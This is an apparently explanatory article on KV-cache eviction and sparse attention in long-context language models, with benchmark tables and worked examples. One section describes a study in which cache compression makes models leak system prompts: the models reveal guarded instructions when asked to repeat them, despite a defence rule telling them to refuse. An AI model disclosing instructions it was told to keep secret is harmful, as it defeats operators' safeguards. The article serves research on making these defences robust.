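For 128,000 tokens, the first step computes about 0.1% of the full map. The few rows it computes can represent the others because a vertical line persists when successive queries are similar, the condition Yang and colleagues derived. But these rows don't reveal a key that mattered only to earlier queries. Heads with other patterns use either blocks or a fixed selection of first and recent tokens.

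The table compares this method with full attention in a LLaMA-3-8B model adapted to long texts. The last row shows the results of applying StreamingLLM's pattern to the prompt, keeping the first 1,000 tokens and a window of about 4,000 recent ones.

| Attention during prefilling | RULER, 4,000 tokens | RULER, 128,000 tokens | Finding a number | Finding a key's partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 97.2 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 14.4 |
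| MInference | 97.7 | 77.6 | 100.0 | 12.8 |
| MInference, same lines for every prompt | – | – | 96.3 | 0.2 |
| First and recent tokens only | 97.2 | 9.4 | 5.1 | 0.8 |

The model in the last row failed even though it kept its first-token sink and could attend to the whole prompt while writing its answer. The restriction applied only during prefilling, when it kept the question's tokens from attending directly to most of the text. This fits the earlier evidence that answers depend on the information that relays near the end of the prompt have gathered.

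Alibaba has since used vertical-slash attention in its Qwen2.5-1M models. *VSPrefill* (2026) replaces the 64 scoring queries with a small trained network that predicts the lines.

### How much attention a model can lose

*The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of skipping query-key scores on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. It used nine tasks and prompts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Sparsity here is the share of scores skipped, so 95% sparsity leaves one score in twenty.

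| Task | Effect of sparsity |
|---|---|
| One question about one document | Little loss even at 95% |
| Several questions or items to find | Substantial loss at 80% to 90% |
| Counting across the whole text, or following scattered clues | Loss at 50% to 67% with some methods |

Sparsity did less harm on longer prompts. At 95% sparsity, the average loss relative to full attention was about 33% at 16,000 tokens, 26% at 32,000 and 20% at 64,000. Keeping the loss near 20% took roughly 1,600, 2,200 and 3,300 keys at these lengths, so the number of keys needed grew more slowly than the text. A large model with sparse attention often beat a smaller one with full attention for the same amount of computation, so high sparsity can be worthwhile despite the loss.

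Nawrot and colleagues also varied how many queries at the end of the prompt they used to choose the vertical and slash lines. The best number depended on the task.

| Task | Average length of question and instructions | Best scoring window |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen questions about a story | 458 tokens | 512 |
| Finding four values in a list | 338 tokens | 512 |
| The other seven tasks | 184 to 244 tokens | 256 |

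The best windows are just long enough to cover the question and instructions, probably because the queries of those tokens match the keys needed for the answer. A window of 256 tokens would leave out 202 tokens of the story questions, so some questions would not influence which keys are kept. On a task with 184 tokens of instructions, a window of 512 would also include 328 tokens of other text, whose queries may match different keys.

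This arrangement suits instructions at the end of a prompt, because they determine which lines the method keeps, and it always keeps the last 64 tokens. A system prompt at the start has neither advantage. The method always keeps the first four tokens, but this preserves the attention sink rather than the rules that follow it.

### Deleting keys from the cache

Sparse attention can leave the cache intact, whereas eviction deletes keys and values permanently. *H2O* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) keeps a running total of the attention each token has received. When the cache is full, it deletes the key and value of the token with the lowest total, but spares the most recent tokens. The 30-billion-parameter model OPT-30B did about as well on six tasks with a fifth of its cache as with all of it.

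When they instead masked the tokens with the highest totals, accuracy fell drastically. They took this to confirm that those tokens are important. But the first token was probably among those masked, so much of the drop may have come from losing the attention sink.

*SnapKV* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) prunes the prompt's keys once, just before the model starts to write. It scores each earlier key by the attention it receives from the queries in a short window at the end of the prompt. Each head keeps the keys in the window and the earlier keys with the highest scores. SnapKV also smooths the scores over neighbouring positions. Without this, a head might keep the country code of a phone number and lose the rest, and the model could then make up the missing digits. A model limited to 1,024 prompt keys could still find one sentence hidden among up to 380,000 tokens, and its accuracy fell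 only slightly beyond 140,000.

In another test, the selected keys changed with the instruction, even when the document stayed the same. If a user asks for a summary and later for a list of names, SnapKV may have deleted keys needed for the list when it chose which to keep for the summary. Nawrot and colleagues found that SnapKV and a variant of it generally did worse than Quest, which keeps the whole cache and chooses small pages of it for each new query, although the variant did better than Quest at finding random strings.

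SnapKV also reports that its votes predicted which keys the model would use, whether the instruction came before or after the document. This is reassuring for a question that governs the whole answer, but less so for a rule that applies to one sentence, because an average over many tokens would hardly change if the method missed that rule's key.

More recent work casts doubt on how well the end of the prompt predicts later attention. *DeferKV* (2026) waits to delete keys until the model has begun to write, so that attention from the answer can inform the choice. But even the start of the answer may come long before a rule applies. In *VeriCache* (2026), a model had to add a feature to a codebase of about 280,000 characters. When another method, KVzip, compressed the cache to a quarter of its size, the model's code went clearly wrong after about 200 lines.

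### A budget of three keys

A small example shows how an instruction can disappear. One head attends to four tokens: a start token that acts as a sink, a one-token instruction about how to write dates, and two ordinary words, A and B. The cache has room for only three of their keys.

| Query | Start | Instruction | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| Instruction | 0.90 | 0.10 | – | – |
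| A | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.18 | – |
| B | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Total | 3.50 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

H2O keeps B because it is the newest key, and deletes the instruction because it has the lowest total attention of the other three. SnapKV, with B as its window, also deletes the instruction, because B's attention to it is only 0.02. StreamingLLM would keep the first token and the two most recent ones, so it would delete the instruction too.

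The deletion does almost no harm until the model reaches a date, because an ordinary query like B's loses only 2% of its attention. The next table leaves out the date query's own key.

| Query at the date | Start | Instruction | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After deletion | 0.50 | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each remaining weight grows fivefold, and the first column stays fairly bright at a row where using the rule would have dimmed it.

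*From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey of compression methods, describes the same weakness: a key that has drawn little attention so far may become critical later. But the instruction may not be lost completely. Other heads may have kept it, and A or B may have absorbed some of its content in earlier layers.

### Several instructions in one prompt

Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still follow instructions after eviction in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*. They ran Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on the 541 prompts of a modified IFEval. Besides StreamingLLM, H2O and SnapKV, they tested TOVA, which keeps the keys that the last token attends to most, and K-Norm, which keeps the key vectors with the smallest norms. They compressed only the part of the cache that held the instructions, after the model had processed them.

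Some kinds of instruction failed much sooner than others. When StreamingLLM deleted little of the cache, models given several instructions almost always followed rules about which language to use, but compliance fell quickly as it deleted more. Chen and colleagues also ranked the kinds of instruction by accuracy. As compression increased, the ranking departed from the uncompressed one sooner in prompts with several instructions than in prompts with one. They take this as evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain the losses, and that eviction also affects instructions in the same prompt unequally.

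Their main case is system prompt leakage. Each system prompt contained a defence, which told the model not to disclose its instructions and to give a fixed refusal if asked for them, and a directive, which contained ordinary IFEval rules. The researchers then either made a request that the directive applied to or asked the model to repeat its instructions. They measured leakage by how much of the directive's wording appeared in the reply.

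When the defence came first, the models still mostly followed the directive under heavy compression. But they also began to reveal it, and leakage rose sharply with StreamingLLM. Leakage fell again at the highest compression because the models had lost too much of the directive to repeat it. Low leakage could therefore mean that the defence was working or that little of the directive was left to leak.

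Reversing the order made the models worse at following the directive. The researchers counted how many keys survived from each part, and the later part usually kept more. To see how this happens, suppose the defence has 90 tokens, the directive has 30, and the cache has room for 48 of these 120 keys. StreamingLLM keeps the first four and the last 44.

| Eviction rule and order | Defence keys kept | Directive keys kept |
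|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM, defence first | 18 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| StreamingLLM, directive first | 44 of 90 | 4 of 30 |
| Equal shares, either order | 36 of 90 | 12 of 30 |

The other methods have their own biases. SnapKV's voting window falls in the later instruction, so it tends to keep that instruction's keys. The version of H2O in this study divides a key's total by the number of tokens that could attend to it. Tokens attend mostly to their neighbours, so early keys end up with low averages. TOVA kept more of the defence in either order, and Chen and colleagues speculate that this is because of the defence's commanding tone. K-Norm treated the two parts most evenly but kept the wrong words within each, so the models still followed the directive badly and leaked it.

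When the defence came first, every token of the directive could attend to it before the deletion. Any of those tokens could have relayed information about the defence to later tokens, and StreamingLLM kept many of them. The models still leaked, so the information those tokens carried was not enough to maintain the refusal.

### Protecting words or sharing the loss

Chen and colleagues tried two repairs that leave the size of the cache unchanged. Whitelisting exempts chosen tokens from deletion, in this case the words that forbid disclosure and prescribe the refusal. Fair eviction keeps the same proportion of each instruction. If the two parts have $n_X$ and $n_Y$ tokens, the numbers kept must satisfy

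$$\frac{b_X}{n_X}=\frac{b_Y}{n_Y}.$$

For the attention-based methods, fair eviction also changes the scoring, counting only the attention each key receives from within its own instruction. Attention from a later instruction therefore can't cause an earlier instruction's keys to be dropped.

To compare the repairs, the researchers averaged the gain in following the directive and the drop in leakage, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives this average over settings that delete 40% to 70% of the cache.

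| Method | Llama3, whitelist | Qwen2.5, whitelist | Llama3, fair | Qwen2.5, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.220 | 0.183 |
| SnapKV | 0.051 | 0.124 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| TOVA | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| H2O | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| K-Norm | 0.001 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

StreamingLLM, which chooses keys only by position, gained the most from fair eviction. Some of the other gains are too small to matter much. With lighter compression included, fair eviction made Qwen2.5 slightly worse under K-Norm.

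Both repairs require someone to mark where each instruction begins and ends or which words matter. Equal shares may also be the wrong choice if one rule is more important than another. Leakage was similar with system prompts of 1,000 to 2,000 words, but at 3,000 to 4,000 words the models leaked even with a full cache. The experiments did not cover deletion while a model is writing.

### Limiting the damage

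Newer methods try to choose better which keys to keep. *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (Hwang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) rates each deletion by how much it would change the model's predictions, and reports the largest gains under heavy compression. This could save a key that draws little attention but has a large effect. The date rule might still be deleted, since losing it changes few predictions until a date comes up.

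*A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction* (Geh, Israel and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best keys to keep is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. It also shows that always keeping the highest-scoring keys can produce an arbitrarily large error. The paper's alternative is to draw keys at random, with high-scoring keys more likely to be drawn, and to give extra weight to any drawn key that was unlikely to be drawn.

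In the three-key example, ten draws with B's attention weights as probabilities would keep an average of 2.4 different keys. The instruction's key would be kept 18% of the time, and if it were drawn once, its weight before normalisation would be five times its original value. Over many draws, the omissions and the increased weights roughly balance out, and the method's error bound shrinks as the number of draws grows. But in any one conversation, a head either keeps the instruction's key or drops it. The method was competitive with existing ones on two long-context benchmarks and performed more consistently across tasks, but neither benchmark tests standing instructions.

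Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction*, limit how often compression does serious harm. They require that quality fall by more than 10 points out of 100, compared with a full cache, on no more than 5% of requests. They test a method on 1,200 requests while keeping 80% of the cache, then 75%, and so on until a setting fails. A setting passes with at most 47 bad results, because

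$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(1200,\,0.05)\le 47\big]\le 0.05 .$$

If the true rate of bad results were 5% or more, a count this low would occur by chance at most one time in twenty. If the first setting fails, the model uses its full cache. The table gives the share of the cache that Llama-3.1-8B had to keep on two benchmarks.

| Method | LongBench | RULER, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 75% | 100% |
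| AdaKV | 65% | 70% |
| DefensiveKV | 40% | 45% |
| Layer-DefensiveKV | 35% | 35% |

On RULER, SnapKV seriously harmed 10.4% of requests even when it kept 80% of the cache. The guarantee covers the whole mix of requests, not each task. Layer-DefensiveKV met the limit on RULER overall but harmed 29% of the requests to find the most common words. A rule against disclosure could fail just as often without breaking the overall limit. An operator who depends on such a rule would need to run the test on requests that push the model to break it.

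### Keeping the sink and losing the rule

All five methods in Chen and colleagues' study probably kept the first token. StreamingLLM does so by design, while H2O, SnapKV and TOVA tend to keep it because it draws so much attention. K-Norm would tend to keep it too, since Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is unusually short. Yet the methods differed widely in which instructions survived, and changing the order of the instructions changed the result. Xiao and colleagues showed that many models need the first-token stripe for stable computation, but keeping it doesn't ensure that a model follows its instructions or explain why it still follows a particular one.

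Instructions may still have useful stripes of their own, even if eviction drops some of their tokens. A method that ranks keys by attention would tend to keep an instruction token with a strong, lasting stripe. But whitelisting a few words of the defence improved the results of H2O, SnapKV and TOVA, which had already ranked those words by attention, so the words evidently mattered more to the refusal than one would expect from the attention they had received.
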